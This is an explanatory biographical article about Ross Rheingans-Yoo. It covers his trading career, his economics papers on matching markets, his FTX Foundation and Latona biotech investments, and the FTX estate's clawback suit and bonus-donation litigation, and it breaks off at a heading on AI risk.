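# Ross Rheingans-Yoo: career in trading, pandemic preparedness and biotech, and public writing on risk and regulation

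## Who is Ross Rheingans-Yoo, and what did he do before 2022?

Ross Rheingans-Yoo is a biotech investor and former quantitative trader who also publishes economics research. On Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, he calls himself an "angel biotech investor", someone who personally invests in young companies in medicine and biology. In 2024, the software entrepreneur Patrick McKenzie interviewed him about how drugs reach patients for an episode of the podcast *Complex Systems* titled *From molecule to medicine, with Ross Rheingans-Yoo*. Rheingans-Yoo shared the episode on the forum LessWrong as his "overall view of what's wrong in the world of drug development".

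Others will know his name from the aftermath of the November 2022 collapse of FTX, an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. Rheingans-Yoo spent most of that year at its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation. The managers of FTX's bankruptcy later made allegations against him. He told McKenzie that they then withdrew the allegations. He also writes on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to find out how money and work can do the most good.

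| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Becomes involved in effective altruism |
| 2016 | Graduates from Harvard with a bachelor's and a master's degree |
| 2016 to 2022 | Trader and educator at Jane Street |
| 2018 to 2021 | Lives and works in Hong Kong for Jane Street |
| 2018 and 2020 | Publishes two economics papers with Ravi Jagadeesan and Scott Kominers |
| January 2019 | Wins the right to direct a $500,000 charitable pool |
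| Early 2022 | Leaves trading for the FTX Foundation |

### Harvard

In 2016 Rheingans-Yoo received an A.B. (Harvard's bachelor's degree) in computer science and mathematics, cum laude and with high honors in field, and an S.M. (a master's degree) in computer science. His undergraduate thesis, "Community-Attribute Models for Bibliographic Reference Information via ...", set out a way to analyse how citation graphs change as new work appears. A citation graph links each publication to the earlier ones it cites, and clusters form where people in one field cite each other. His model attaches community labels to this network. Margo Seltzer, a computer scientist, advised him, and he worked closely with Daniel Margo.

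He also held a research fellowship in Seltzer's systems lab and was a teaching fellow for two courses, operating systems and Harvard's introduction to programming. During another fellowship, at the university's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, he worked on economic design with Kominers and Jagadeesan, who became his co-authors.

### Jane Street

A quantitative trader buys and sells financial assets such as shares, using data and mathematical models to estimate what each is worth. The profit on any one trade may be small, so the trader has to be slightly more accurate than the market over many trades. Jane Street trades this way and has offices in New York, London, Amsterdam, Hong Kong and Singapore. Rheingans-Yoo told McKenzie that he spent five and a half years at the firm, first in New York and then in Hong Kong, which fits a start in 2016 and a departure at the beginning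 of 2022.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum (listed in *All of Ross Rheingans-Yoo's Comments + Replies*), Rheingans-Yoo described himself as a trader at a New York firm who worked on "education and training for new traders". He was advising someone about to join a trading firm to put their question to the hiring manager. He reasoned that the firm had already committed substantial resources to preparing them and probably cared more about their success than anyone they had met in college.

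What he taught, and how, is not public. Trading firms usually keep their curricula private to avoid helping competitors, according to the notes to McKenzie's *How the Smart Money teaches trading with Ricki Heicklen*. Heicklen, who traded US equities at Jane Street for two and a half years, shared his liking for teaching and told *Complex Systems* that the summer internship was by far the best part of the job.

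He still explains medicine in a trader's terms. He told McKenzie that a clinical trial is like looking at the world through a small keyhole. He said the truth is out there, but each patient is a noisy anecdote, so investigators use statistics to work out how many anecdotes they need to see it clearly. He added that one of his biggest surprises on leaving public equity markets was how many easy improvements nobody had tried in clinical trials.

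### Who gains from a market: the "lone wolf" result

Rheingans-Yoo continued his economics research while he worked as a trader. He wrote two papers with Jagadeesan and Kominers, *Strategy-Proofness of Worker-Optimal Matching with Continuously Transferable Utility* (2018) and *Lone Wolves in Competitive Equilibria* (2020), according to Jagadeesan's publication list, *Working Papers*.

The 2020 paper is about markets for goods that cannot be divided, such as houses. A competitive equilibrium in such a market is a set of prices and an allocation of the goods at which everyone has what they like best at those prices and supply equals demand. These markets can have many equilibria, and an economist who cannot tell which one will occur can predict less, so it helps to find statements that hold in all of them.

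Suppose a seller values a house at 3, and two buyers value it at 10 and 6. Both buyers want the house at any price below 6, and neither wants it above 10. Any price from 6 to 10 is an equilibrium, and in each case the first buyer gets the house. The price determines how the first buyer and the seller split a total gain of 7. At a price of 8, for example, the buyer gains 2 and the seller gains 5. The second buyer gains nothing at any of these prices.

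The theorem generalizes this. An agent who does not trade in one competitive equilibrium gets only the no-trade payoff in all of them. The name comes from a result by McVitie and Wilson (1970) about matching without money, where anyone left single in one stable outcome is single in all of them. With money, the conclusion has to be about payoffs instead, because an agent may trade in one equilibrium but not in another. For example, if the second buyer's value were 10, the two buyers would tie. The only equilibrium price would be 10, and either buyer could end up with the house, but whoever bought it would pay exactly what it was worth to them and gain nothing.

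The proof uses a fact economists have known since the 1960s: combining the allocation from one equilibrium with the prices from another gives an equilibrium. If an agent keeps their original goods in the first equilibrium, then keeping them must also be a best choice at the second equilibrium's prices. The agent's trades in the second equilibrium therefore leave them no better off than not trading.

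The exact theorem adds little on its own, because when everyone values money in the same way, there is usually only one efficient allocation, so the same people trade in every equilibrium anyway. The paper's approximate version applies more widely. An outcome is an ε-equilibrium if the market clears and the total amount by which agents fall short of their best choices is at most ε. If nobody in some group trades in an ε-equilibrium, then in any δ-equilibrium the group's total gain over not trading is at most δ + ε.

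In the house example, where the two buyers have values of 10 and 6, suppose the second buyer gets the house at a price of 6. The seller and the second buyer are doing as well as they can at that price, but the first buyer, who does not trade, misses a gain of 4. This is therefore an ε-equilibrium with ε = 4. By the theorem, the first buyer can gain at most 4 in any exact equilibrium (where δ = 0), which is what that buyer earns at the lowest equilibrium price.

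All this assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much money they have. The paper relaxes this assumption slightly. If each agent's preferences are within a small distance η of satisfying it, idle agents can gain only a little in other equilibria, and the steps of the proof limit that gain to 6η times the number of agents. This limit is loose in a large market because it grows with every agent added, including agents unconnected to the group in question.

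The result fails when income effects are strong, meaning that paying more for something leaves a person poor enough to change what they want. In the paper's counterexample, a builder can put up an expensive house at a cost of 110 or a cheap one at a cost of 50, and a different estate agent handles each type. The consumer values the expensive house more but switches to the cheap one when prices are high, perhaps because of the upkeep and taxes on the expensive one. The market has one equilibrium in which the expensive house sells and another in which the cheap one sells. In each, the agent for the house that sells keeps 5 and the other agent is idle. If money were worth the same to everyone at every level of wealth, the builder and the consumer would agree on which sale was better, and at most one of the agents could take a cut.

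The 2018 paper, though published first, applies the theorem to labour markets in which salaries start high and fall until each firm can hire the workers it wants. The three economists used the lone wolf result to prove that a worker cannot gain by misstating their preferences in this process. The standard proof for markets without continuous payments already relied on a lone wolf theorem, but no such theorem existed for markets with continuous payments until this work.

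### When lying pays in a matching market

Rheingans-Yoo's solo paper is about markets without prices, such as the assignment of doctors to hospitals. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. A market can have more than one stable matching. If Doctor A prefers Hospital X and Doctor B prefers Hospital Y, while X prefers B and Y prefers A, then giving both doctors their favourite is stable, and so is giving both hospitals theirs.

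That gap makes manipulation possible. In the usual procedure, doctors apply in order of preference and each hospital keeps its best applicant so far, which here gives the doctors their favourites. But if X pretends that A is unacceptable, A applies to Y, Y drops B for A, and B goes to X, giving X its first choice. Economists call the set of stable matchings the core. When the core contains only one matching, a hospital gains nothing from this trick.

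*Two-Sided Matching Markets with Correlated Random Preferences* (2019) reviews earlier results on large markets. Immorlica and Mahdian studied markets where one side ranks only a few random partners, and Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno studied markets with slightly more people on one side than the other. In both, the share of people with more than one possible stable partner shrinks to zero as the market grows.

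Rheingans-Yoo (2024), in *Large random matching markets with localized preference structures can exhibit large cores*, found a family of markets where the scope for manipulation stays substantial even when the markets are large and unbalanced. Preferences in these markets have a local structure, which he borrowed from the "small-world" network model of Watts and Strogatz, where most links join near neighbours and a few connect distant points. Agents' welfare also differs more from one stable matching to another when preferences have this structure.

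The word "can" in the title matters because the result concerns a class of models and does not establish that any particular real market has a large core. Rheingans-Yoo concludes that size and imbalance may not be enough to explain why some markets have small cores, and he discusses other explanations. A version of the paper was circulating by 2020. *Two-Sided Matching Markets with Correlated Random Preferences* groups it with work by Biró, Hassidim, Romm and Shorer as a counterweight to the reassuring results, on the grounds that geography and social status shape what people want.

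### From trading towards medicine

Rheingans-Yoo was interested in how to give money away effectively before he worked at FTX. His *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* (2020) dates his involvement in effective altruism to 2014. In a donor lottery, many people pay into a pool and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. He entered one anonymously, and the January 2019 draw put him in charge of $500,000. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2* (2020) discusses the Covid-19 pandemic and the potential of vaccine-related projects. He began working on pandemics professionally about a year later.

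The offer from the FTX Foundation came at the beginning of 2022. He told McKenzie that he took it because he expected more exciting and timely projects than his recent ones. The job brought him into drug development, a field with its own gatekeeper. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may test a new medicine on people and, years later, whether it may sell it. A company first tests the drug on animals and then applies to the FDA for permission to give it to humans. Three phases of trials usually follow. Rheingans-Yoo gave McKenzie rough odds for each step:

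| Step | What it is for | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety, usually in healthy volunteers | About two-thirds |
| Phase 2 | First evidence that the drug works in patients | 40% to 50% |
| Phase 3 | A decisive trial on terms agreed with the FDA | About two-thirds |
| FDA decision | Permission to sell | About 85% |

In summary, he said that between one in ten and one in six drugs make it from the first human dose to approval, which takes seven to ten years. Multiplying the rates he listed gives a slightly higher success rate of 15% to 19%, or roughly one in seven to one in five. He was speaking from memory, and McKenzie added a note pointing readers to academic research for comparison.

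## What has he done in pandemic preparedness and biotech?

Rheingans-Yoo entered the field as a program officer at the FTX Foundation, a job that involves finding projects for a charity to fund and overseeing them once funded. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and another former Jane Street trader, recruited him, and they worked out the terms in a shared Google Doc, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Employee Recruited by Sam Bankman-Fried Wants $275,000 Bonus* (2023). Rheingans-Yoo said he expected the job to include leading Latona Biosciences Group, a Bahamas non-profit that put FTX-linked money into life science companies. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. Rheingans-Yoo has said in a sworn statement that he did not know about the fraud.

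### The FTX Foundation portfolio

At the Foundation he managed projects in pandemic preparedness, biosecurity and global health, according to *Ross Rheingans-Yoo*, a short profile by Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California. The profile describes four areas of the Foundation's work but does not specify which projects he managed or how much money each received.

One area of his work was supporting clinical researchers in developing regions. A treatment can work differently where patients reach a clinic late or carry other infections, so results from rich countries don't always apply there. Also, if an outbreak starts somewhere with no trial staff and no working ethics board, months can pass before anyone there can test a drug.

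The Foundation also backed vaccines and antivirals whose developers made global access a core priority. A vaccine that needs a deep freezer is of little use to a clinic without reliable electricity, and storage, price and ease of manufacture are easier to design for at the start than to fix later. This work included broad-spectrum antivirals, which act against many viruses. Most antivirals attack a protein found in one virus or a few related ones, so they can be useless against a new threat. A company could take a broad-spectrum drug through safety testing before a pandemic, and governments could stockpile it without knowing which virus was coming. But viruses have few parts in common, so some candidates instead block something in the patient's own cells that many viruses need, which raises the risk of side effects.

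The Foundation envisioned tracking pathogens worldwide with metagenomic sequencing to give early warning of outbreaks. An ordinary PCR test detects a genetic sequence chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as a nasal swab or sewage, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody thought to look for. It is expensive because nearly everything in the sample is human or bacterial. If one fragment in a million comes from the virus, a laboratory has to read ten million fragments to find about ten viral ones. The Foundation wanted this sequencing to be widely accessible, which makes sense because a warning system can only catch an outbreak early if it operates where the outbreak begins.

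The last area was human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment quickly. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers wait for volunteers to catch the disease in daily life. If 1% of unvaccinated people catch it in six months, a comparison group of 10,000 would produce 100 cases in that time. If deliberate infection works in 70% of unvaccinated volunteers, a group of 50 would produce 35 cases within weeks.

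The obvious objection to challenge trials is that researchers expose people to harm. They usually limit the danger by choosing young, healthy adults and a mild or treatable infection, but this makes the results less informative about older or sicker people. The trials are also too small to detect rare side effects. Rheingans-Yoo has continued to support them. In January 2026 a judge allowed him to send $650,000 of his FTX bonus to 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for challenge trials, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026).

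### How Latona worked

Latona dates from 9 May 2022. According to a legal complaint from the FTX estate, the managers who collect FTX's assets to repay its creditors, Bankman-Fried created the company and then hired Rheingans-Yoo to lead it. *TOGETHER Files 2 extra*, a newsletter article by Do Your Own Research based on court papers, cites the complaint.

GreenLight Biosciences' *Prospectus* (2022), an investor document filed with the US securities regulator, gives firmer evidence of who was in charge of Latona. It lists three directors: Rheingans-Yoo, Bankman-Fried and Valdez Russell, a former communications executive at FTX's Bahamian business. They jointly controlled the voting and sale of Latona's GreenLight shares. Each disclaimed ownership of the shares except for any financial interest he might have in them.

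Bloomberg reported from his court filings that Rheingans-Yoo's duties included researching charities, meeting potential recipients and talking to their founders and executives. He said that Latona got its capital through loan agreements with Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried also owned. The FTX estate sued in 2023 to recover the money. It alleged that the money was a mixture of customer and corporate funds and that Latona was a "sham" non-profit. Rheingans-Yoo denied this and has said that the estate later withdrew its allegations against him.

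OffshoreAlert's *Alameda Research*, a listing of court cases, includes the full names of the six companies that the estate sued.

| Company | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Life Sciences | $53.25 million | Mainly an agreement for future shares |
| GreenLight Biosciences | $5.5 million | 1,403,061 shares |
| Lumen Bioscience, Riboscience, Genetic Networks and 4J Therapeutics | About $12.25 million in total | No public split by company |

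The $12.25 million figure is the $17.75 million that Do Your Own Research reports for the five smaller recipients, minus GreenLight's $5.5 million. The payments in the table add up to $71 million, slightly less than the newsletter's overall total of $71.5 million.

Latona's interests in the five smaller companies included shares, a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) and future royalties (a cut of later sales). GreenLight's filing covers only a purchase of shares, so the note and royalties probably came from the other four.

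Some of the money was a gift. *FTX administrators file to recover $71M from its philanthropic and life science* (The Block, 2023) quotes the estate's complaint, which refers to "investments in and donations to" life science companies by Latona and the FTX Foundation together. The payments ran from February to October 2022. Latona did not exist until May, so it cannot have made the first of them, though later accounts often attribute the whole sum to it.

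People outside FTX also confused the FTX Foundation with Latona. GreenLight raised about $108 million in August 2022 by selling new shares to selected investors. Global AgInvesting's *GreenLight Biosciences Secures $109M Through Private Placement* lists the FTX Foundation as one of them, but GreenLight's own filing lists Latona instead. The filing is better evidence because it identifies the legal holder of the shares.

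Because of that filing, GreenLight is also the only investment whose early performance the public can calculate. On 11 August 2022, Latona paid $5.5 million, or $3.92 a share, for about 5% of the new shares, which gave it just under 1% of the company. By 23 September the price had fallen to $1.92, so the stake was worth about $2.7 million.

GreenLight worked with RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions inside cells, and had one division for human health and another for plants. When it announced the August funding, it stressed a plan to protect crops by applying RNA to them from outside. Its link to pandemic preparedness was a vaccine project, which also involved the company that received most of the money.

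### Platform Life Sciences and the TOGETHER trials

Platform Life Sciences, a Canadian company, owned and operated TOGETHER, a series of trials that mostly tested cheap, existing drugs against COVID-19. Its chief executive, Edward Mills, testified about its business before the bankruptcy judge, Dorsey (2023), in *Alameda Research Ltd. & FTX Trading Ltd. v. Platform Life Sciences Inc*.

TOGETHER is a platform trial, in which several treatments share one comparison group. Testing three drugs with 500 patients in each group would take 3,000 patients in separate trials, each with its own placebo group, but only 2,000 in a platform trial. Researchers can also drop a failing drug and add a new one without setting up another trial, which is useful in a pandemic. Companies have little reason to pay for a large trial of an old drug that anyone can manufacture, so these trials tend to depend on charity.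 On paper, the project fitted the Foundation's aims well.

Platform Life Sciences nevertheless planned to earn money. In its pitch to FTX, the company proposed to sell clinical trials in three packages, priced at $10.4 million, $16.9 million and $35.75 million, according to the newsletter Do Your Own Research. The newsletter found only one commercial customer, Eiger BioPharmaceuticals, which had commissioned a trial of the antiviral peginterferon lambda in 2021. That trial ended in February 2022.

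The same month, Platform Life Sciences received a $3.25 million grant. The newsletter attributes it to Latona, but the date is again too early for that. If the $53.25 million includes this grant, $50 million remains for the later investment.

Latona invested through a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), in which the investor pays immediately and receives shares later, usually when the company next raises money. Unlike a loan, a SAFE normally has no interest or repayment date. In one common version, the two sides agree on a maximum valuation. If that maximum is $10 million, someone who invests $1 million gets at least 10% of the company just before the new investors come in. Latona's agreement would have converted into 53.8% of Platform Life Sciences. Do Your Own Research points out that this could scare off other investors, since raising money from them would trigger the conversion.

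The sum was also very large for the company's operations at the time. Its budget showed costs of just over $800,000 for the second quarter of 2022, and at that rate $53.25 million would have lasted about 16 years. The company planned to spend up to $10 million a quarter by the end of 2023, enough to use up the money in little more than a year. So the size of the investment made sense only if the expansion went ahead.

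There was little public sign of an expansion by November 2023. Since the money arrived, TOGETHER had carried out one trial, which combined fluvoxamine, an antidepressant, with inhaled budesonide, an asthma steroid. In February 2023, Platform Life Sciences and GreenLight had announced another trial, in Rwanda, of an mRNA vaccine meant to work against all variants of COVID-19. It would have served two of the Foundation's aims, accessible vaccines and research in developing regions, but it was shelved in August before it began. The newsletter did not have the company's spending figures, and inferred from the lack of new trials that spending had probably not grown as planned.

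### Alvea

Alvea's launch post and closing notice do not mention Rheingans-Yoo, and his Sunnylands and Manifund profiles do not mention Alvea, although some accounts link him to the vaccine startup, which had roots in effective altruism. Alvea launched in 2022 to supply DNA vaccines to low- and middle-income countries, starting with one against the Omicron variant of COVID-19. DNA vaccines work much like mRNA vaccines but are easier to make and need no special storage. The launch post named Ethan Alley, Grigory Khimulya, Cate Hall and Kyle Fish as the company's leaders. Alvea reached a Phase 1 trial in under six months, then dropped the vaccine during the follow-up period because the changing pandemic had weakened the case for it. After looking for a new direction for about another year, the leaders closed the company and returned the remaining money to investors. The closing notice thanked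 investors and donors without naming them. Alvea's aims closely matched those of the FTX Foundation, which may explain the association with Rheingans-Yoo, but none of these documents shows that he founded, worked for or funded the company, or that the Foundation funded it.

### Angel investing and small grants

Less is public about what Rheingans-Yoo has done with his own money. His Manifund profile doesn't name any company he has invested in. He dealt with the Latona companies as a director of a non-profit, using other people's money.

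The profile lists seven donations totaling $800. Most went to work on pandemics and infectious disease, including an introductory course on biosecurity, an estimate of the yearly harm from airborne disease, a symposium on preventing worst-case pandemics and a project to build anti-mosquito drones. Each gift was only $100 or $200, so they are better evidence of his interests than of where he thinks large sums should go.

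His comments on other people's proposals are more informative. One applicant wanted about $20,000 to test a new way of redesigning genes. The applicant planned to make plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry a gene into a cell, for 30 genes at about $50 per plasmid. Rheingans-Yoo multiplied 30 genes by three copies by $50, got $4,500, and asked why the applicant had written $13,500. Then he noticed that each gene needed three copies of three kinds of plasmid (the original, the new design and a competitor's design). That makes 270 plasmids, which do cost $13,500. He posted a correction and told readers to ignore his earlier comment.

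Once the total was settled, he asked which suppliers the applicant had compared for the plasmids, which made up more than 65% of the budget, and whether $50 was the bulk rate or the price of a single order. The price seemed high to him, though he said he had no experience in that part of the supply chain. He also asked what the applicant would do with $1,000, $3,000, $10,000 or $15,000. He asked whether other funders were interested, since his money would change little if someone else would have paid anyway.

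Rheingans-Yoo was considering contributing at least $1,000 and wanted to know whether a smaller pilot could settle the main scientific doubt. The applicant claimed a very large effect, which Rheingans-Yoo put at perhaps +200%, or a tripling. An effect that large should be visible in a few genes, so he suggested testing 3 genes for about $3,000 and paying the other $17,000 or so for the remaining 27 only if the result was clear.

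Running all 30 at once would be faster, but he guessed there was a 30% chance that the money for the last 27 would be wasted. On those figures, the expected waste is 30% of $17,000, or $5,100. The pilot would take extra time, though, and it might miss an effect that the full test would have found. Rheingans-Yoo asked the applicant to estimate the delay and to tell him if 3 genes had less than a 90% chance of giving a definitive result in a case where all 30 would come out positive. The project is not among his listed donations.

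He took a similar approach to a proposal about pregnancy in older women. He asked which stages a budget of $20,000 to $30,000 would cover and which would have to wait for later grants. He then asked whether the team could test the concept on a small scale with a $5,000 microscope objective and borrowed laboratory equipment before paying for a version that could process many samples.

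## What did the FTX estate claim against him, and what did the courts decide?

Rheingans-Yoo and the FTX estate have fought two disputes in the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware. The first was about money that FTX had paid to others. In July 2023 the estate sued him, Latona, Bankman-Fried, six life science companies and others to recover about $71 million. That dispute appears to have ended without a ruling on his conduct. The second was about money that Rheingans-Yoo said FTX owed him for his work. He won the latest round in January 2026, and the estate appealed.

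### How a bankrupt company recovers past payments

When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing its estate can ask a court to reverse some of its earlier payments. Suppose a company has $60 million and owes $100 million, so its creditors can expect 60 cents on the dollar. If it had given away $10 million just before the bankruptcy, they would get only 50 cents. Overpaying for an investment has a similar effect. If the company paid $10 million for shares worth $4 million, its creditors are $6 million worse off.

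The estate relied on three sections of the US Bankruptcy Code, which Dorsey listed in his December 2023 ruling. Section 548 covers payments from the two years before the bankruptcy. A court can undo a payment if the company made it to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. It can also undo one, whatever the company's intent, if the company was insolvent and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. Section 544 lets the estate use similar state laws, which often cover older payments. Section 550 lets it collect from the first recipient and from later ones, unless the later ones gave value in good faith.

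A laboratory that did nothing wrong in accepting a grant might still have to return it, because it gave nothing in exchange. A company that sold shares at a fair price has a much better defence, which is probably why the estate argued at such length that Latona's investments were poor.

### What the estate alleged about Rheingans-Yoo

The six companies had received the $71 million, so the estate needed a different legal theory for Rheingans-Yoo. It accused him of aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty by Bankman-Fried. Fiduciary duty is the obligation of someone who runs a company to act in the company's interest. The complaint alleged that Bankman-Fried spent company money for his own benefit, and that Rheingans-Yoo knowingly helped him or failed to prevent it.

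In one count, the estate put the harm to Alameda at $68.3 million. Another count concerned the $3.25 million grant to Platform Life Sciences and also named Nick Beckstead, who led the FTX Foundation.

The estate did not allege that either man knew about the central fraud at FTX. It did allege that Rheingans-Yoo knew that the investments had almost no prospect of giving Alameda fair value and that Bankman-Fried was personally benefiting from them.

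Much of the detail in the complaint was about how hastily money was sent. According to the estate, in May 2022 Rheingans-Yoo asked the head of operations at FTX's venture capital arm to wire $50 million to Platform Life Sciences on behalf of Latona, which had no bank account yet. She asked why the sum was $50 million when the investment agreement was for $35 million. He replied that the other $15 million was an advance under a separate purchase agreement, for which he had an email but no formal contract. He offered to send the $35 million first and do the paperwork for the rest. The estate alleged that nobody tried to write up the $15 million deal until September.

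The estate also alleged that he offered Lumen Bioscience more than $3 million on a "handshake basis", though the parties signed an agreement before the money was paid. In another case, the estate said Latona invested on his recommendation even though Beckstead had called the deal "unattractive".

If the complaint describes these exchanges accurately, they show that Latona's financial controls were weak. They are much poorer evidence that Rheingans-Yoo thought the investments were bad or knew that Bankman-Fried was gaining from them, because someone who believed in a pandemic project and was impatient to start it could have written the same messages.

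The estate also had to explain how Bankman-Fried could benefit from investments held by a non-profit, which would normally keep any profits. Bloomberg reported that the estate alleged the money served his "personal aggrandizement". In *FTX, Dead for 3 Years, Donates $650,000*, an article for the cryptocurrency news site Odaily, jk wrote that the alleged purpose was to build political influence. But companies often give to charity for their reputation, and that alone doesn't make the gifts improper.

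The complaint also alleged that Bankman-Fried and Rheingans-Yoo both intended to profit personally if any of the companies succeeded. The estate made this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they suspect something but lack direct knowledge of it.

### His reply

Rheingans-Yoo denied the allegations. In the sworn statement that Bloomberg reported in November 2023, he said he was not part of the inner circle that knew about the misuse of customer funds and had not aided and abetted any breach of duty by Bankman-Fried. His lawyers said Latona was a duly organized non-profit, funded by loans from Alameda, and that he took his work there seriously.

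If Alameda lent the money to Latona, it received a right to repayment, which weakens the claim that it got nothing of value in exchange. The value of that right would have depended on Latona's ability to repay, and therefore heavily on the performance of its known assets, which were stakes in young biotech companies.

The estate also alleged that Latona's investments were made with little or no due diligence (the checks an investor makes before buying). Rheingans-Yoo said that each investment had been carefully analyzed, according to jk.

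### How the suit ended

By the end of October 2023, most of the defendants had a tentative settlement. Latona would hand the estate its interests in the five smaller companies, and the estate would drop its other claims against the parties to the deal, according to Do Your Own Research. The court paused the case against Beckstead and the five companies. But the deal depended on the estate accepting Rheingans-Yoo's claim for $993,611.08 in unpaid salary and bonus, which the estate denied owing.

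Platform Life Sciences did not join the deal. It argued that an American court had no authority over it because it was a Canadian company. Dorsey rejected the argument in December 2023, though he let the company raise it again once the estate had gathered more evidence about the company's American connections. He found the company's evidence unpersuasive and its chief executive's testimony not credible. The ruling concerned only whether the company could be sued in the United States, not Rheingans-Yoo's conduct or whether the payments were improper.

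A month later, FTX asked the court to approve a $16 million settlement of a suit over philanthropic gifts to entities tied to Bankman-Fried (Wittenberg, 2024, *FTX Strikes $16M Deal To End Donations Clawback Suit*). This may well be the deal that ended the Latona case, since the timing and description fit. If so, the cash was less than a quarter of what the estate had sought.

Rheingans-Yoo told McKenzie that the estate withdrew its allegations against him, which also suggests that his part of the case is over. jk wrote after the January 2026 ruling that the $71 million suit was ongoing, but the same article dates that ruling to January 2025, so the article is weak evidence about the state of the litigation. No news outlet appears to have reported the final terms for Rheingans-Yoo, including whether he gave anything up.

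No court has found that Rheingans-Yoo knew about the fraud, that he helped Bankman-Fried breach his duties, or that Latona was a sham. A withdrawal is also not a ruling that the allegations were false.

### The claim for unpaid wages and bonus

The pay dispute goes back to the Google Doc that set out Rheingans-Yoo's terms. His base salary was $100,000, Bloomberg reported, but most of his pay was to come from bonuses. According to jk, the document promised a discretionary bonus of at least $1 million, half in cash and half as a donation to a charity of his choice.

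jk writes that in September 2022 Bankman-Fried told Rheingans-Yoo his bonus for the first half of the year would be $650,000 in cash and $650,000 in grants he could direct to charities associated with effective altruism. The court papers call the second part "foundation direction units". FTX went bankrupt two months later, before Rheingans-Yoo had told it where to send the grants.

| Part of the bonus | Amount | What happened |
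|---|---|---|
| Cash that FTX paid | $375,000 | He received it about two months before the bankruptcy |
| Remaining cash | $275,000 | He said FTX still owed it, and the estate said he had taken it in options |
| Foundation direction units | $650,000 | The court let him send it to charity, and the estate appealed |

The two disputed amounts total $925,000, about $68,600 less than the $993,611.08 in the tentative settlement. The difference is close to eight months of his base salary, so it is probably the unpaid wages that jk also lists.

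The estate argued that FTX had already paid the $275,000, because Rheingans-Yoo had chosen to take part of his bonus as options in companies affiliated with FTX. He denied this. An option is a right to buy shares at a set price, and it is usually worthless once a company is bankrupt because shareholders get nothing until creditors, including anyone still owed cash, have been paid in full. What he had agreed to before the collapse could therefore decide whether he got $275,000 or nothing. jk does not report how this part of the claim ended.

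The claim for the direction units was more unusual, since Rheingans-Yoo was asking for money he could not keep. If the units were part of his wages, FTX owed him the donation as it would have owed him cash. If they were only a plan for FTX's own giving, other creditors could object that a bankrupt company should pay its debts before it makes donations. According to jk, the bankruptcy court eventually ruled that he was entitled to the $650,000. The estate had also recovered enough to pay ordinary creditors in full, so the claim was worth its face value.

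### Which charity could have the money

Rheingans-Yoo first chose Manifold for Charity, the charitable arm of the prediction market company Manifold Markets. The estate objected. According to jk, it was suing Manifold to recover earlier FTX money, and Rheingans-Yoo sat on the charity's board. The estate argued that he would control how the charity spent the donation and would in effect be paying himself. It also argued that the donation would continue a pattern of FTX insiders using creditors' money to improve their reputations and help their friends in effective altruism.

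The board seat was a conflict of interest because it would have given him a say over the money after he donated it. But a board member does not own a charity's funds, so calling the donation a payment to himself was an exaggeration.

In September 2025 he told the court that the estate's opposition was a baseless "vendetta" and asked for sanctions, which are penalties for misusing the legal process, such as an order to pay the other side's legal costs (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group*, 2025). The estate replied that his request was a tactic to deter it from pursuing its claims (Perera, *FTX Trust Fights To Claw Back $650K Charity Donation*, 2025).

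According to jk, Rheingans-Yoo then offered to send the money to 1Day Sooner instead, as a compromise. This explains why earlier news reports name a different recipient. The change addressed the objections specific to Manifold, but the estate refused, arguing that the court's order let him direct the money to "the" effective altruism charity, meaning a single one, and that he had already made his choice. The heading *"The" vs. "a"* in Levine (2026), *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism*, appears to refer to this argument.

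The estate had opposed Rheingans-Yoo's first choice of charity, then argued that he couldn't make a second choice because he was bound by the first. If the court had accepted both arguments, he would have had the right to direct $650,000 to charity but no charity to send it to.

### The 2026 ruling and the appeal

Judge Karen Owens ruled for Rheingans-Yoo at a hearing on 20 January 2026. She said he could send the $650,000 to 1Day Sooner because the estate had no credible basis for opposing it, Bloomberg Law reported. *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that she also said the estate's efforts had harmed everyone involved. According to jk, she called the litigation wasteful and granted the request for sanctions, which is rare in bankruptcy cases.

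She criticized how the estate had handled the donation. That criticism did not resolve the 2023 allegations, which were not part of this dispute.

The estate filed a notice of appeal two days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). The appeal went to the federal district court in Delaware, where *FTX Trust To Appeal Loss On Ch. 11 Charity Claim Dispute* (Lever, 2026) lists it as case number 1:26-cv-00078. A district judge hearing a bankruptcy appeal decides legal questions afresh but normally accepts the bankruptcy judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. The district judge could therefore reinterpret the order, although courts often defer to a judge's reading of her own court's orders.

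Bloomberg Law said the appeal concerned the "allowance" of Rheingans-Yoo's claim, which is a court's acceptance that a bankrupt company owes a creditor money. The estate may therefore be contesting more than the choice of charity. As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a result.

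## What has he argued about AI risk, drug regulation and giving?

In 2022 the Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's grant program for long-term problems, offered prizes to anyone who could change its estimates of the risk from AI. Rheingans-Yoo's most detailed public argument about AI appears to be a set of comments on one entry. He disclosed that he worked for the Foundation and said he had no connection to the prizes or the judging.

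### Averages and the risk from AI

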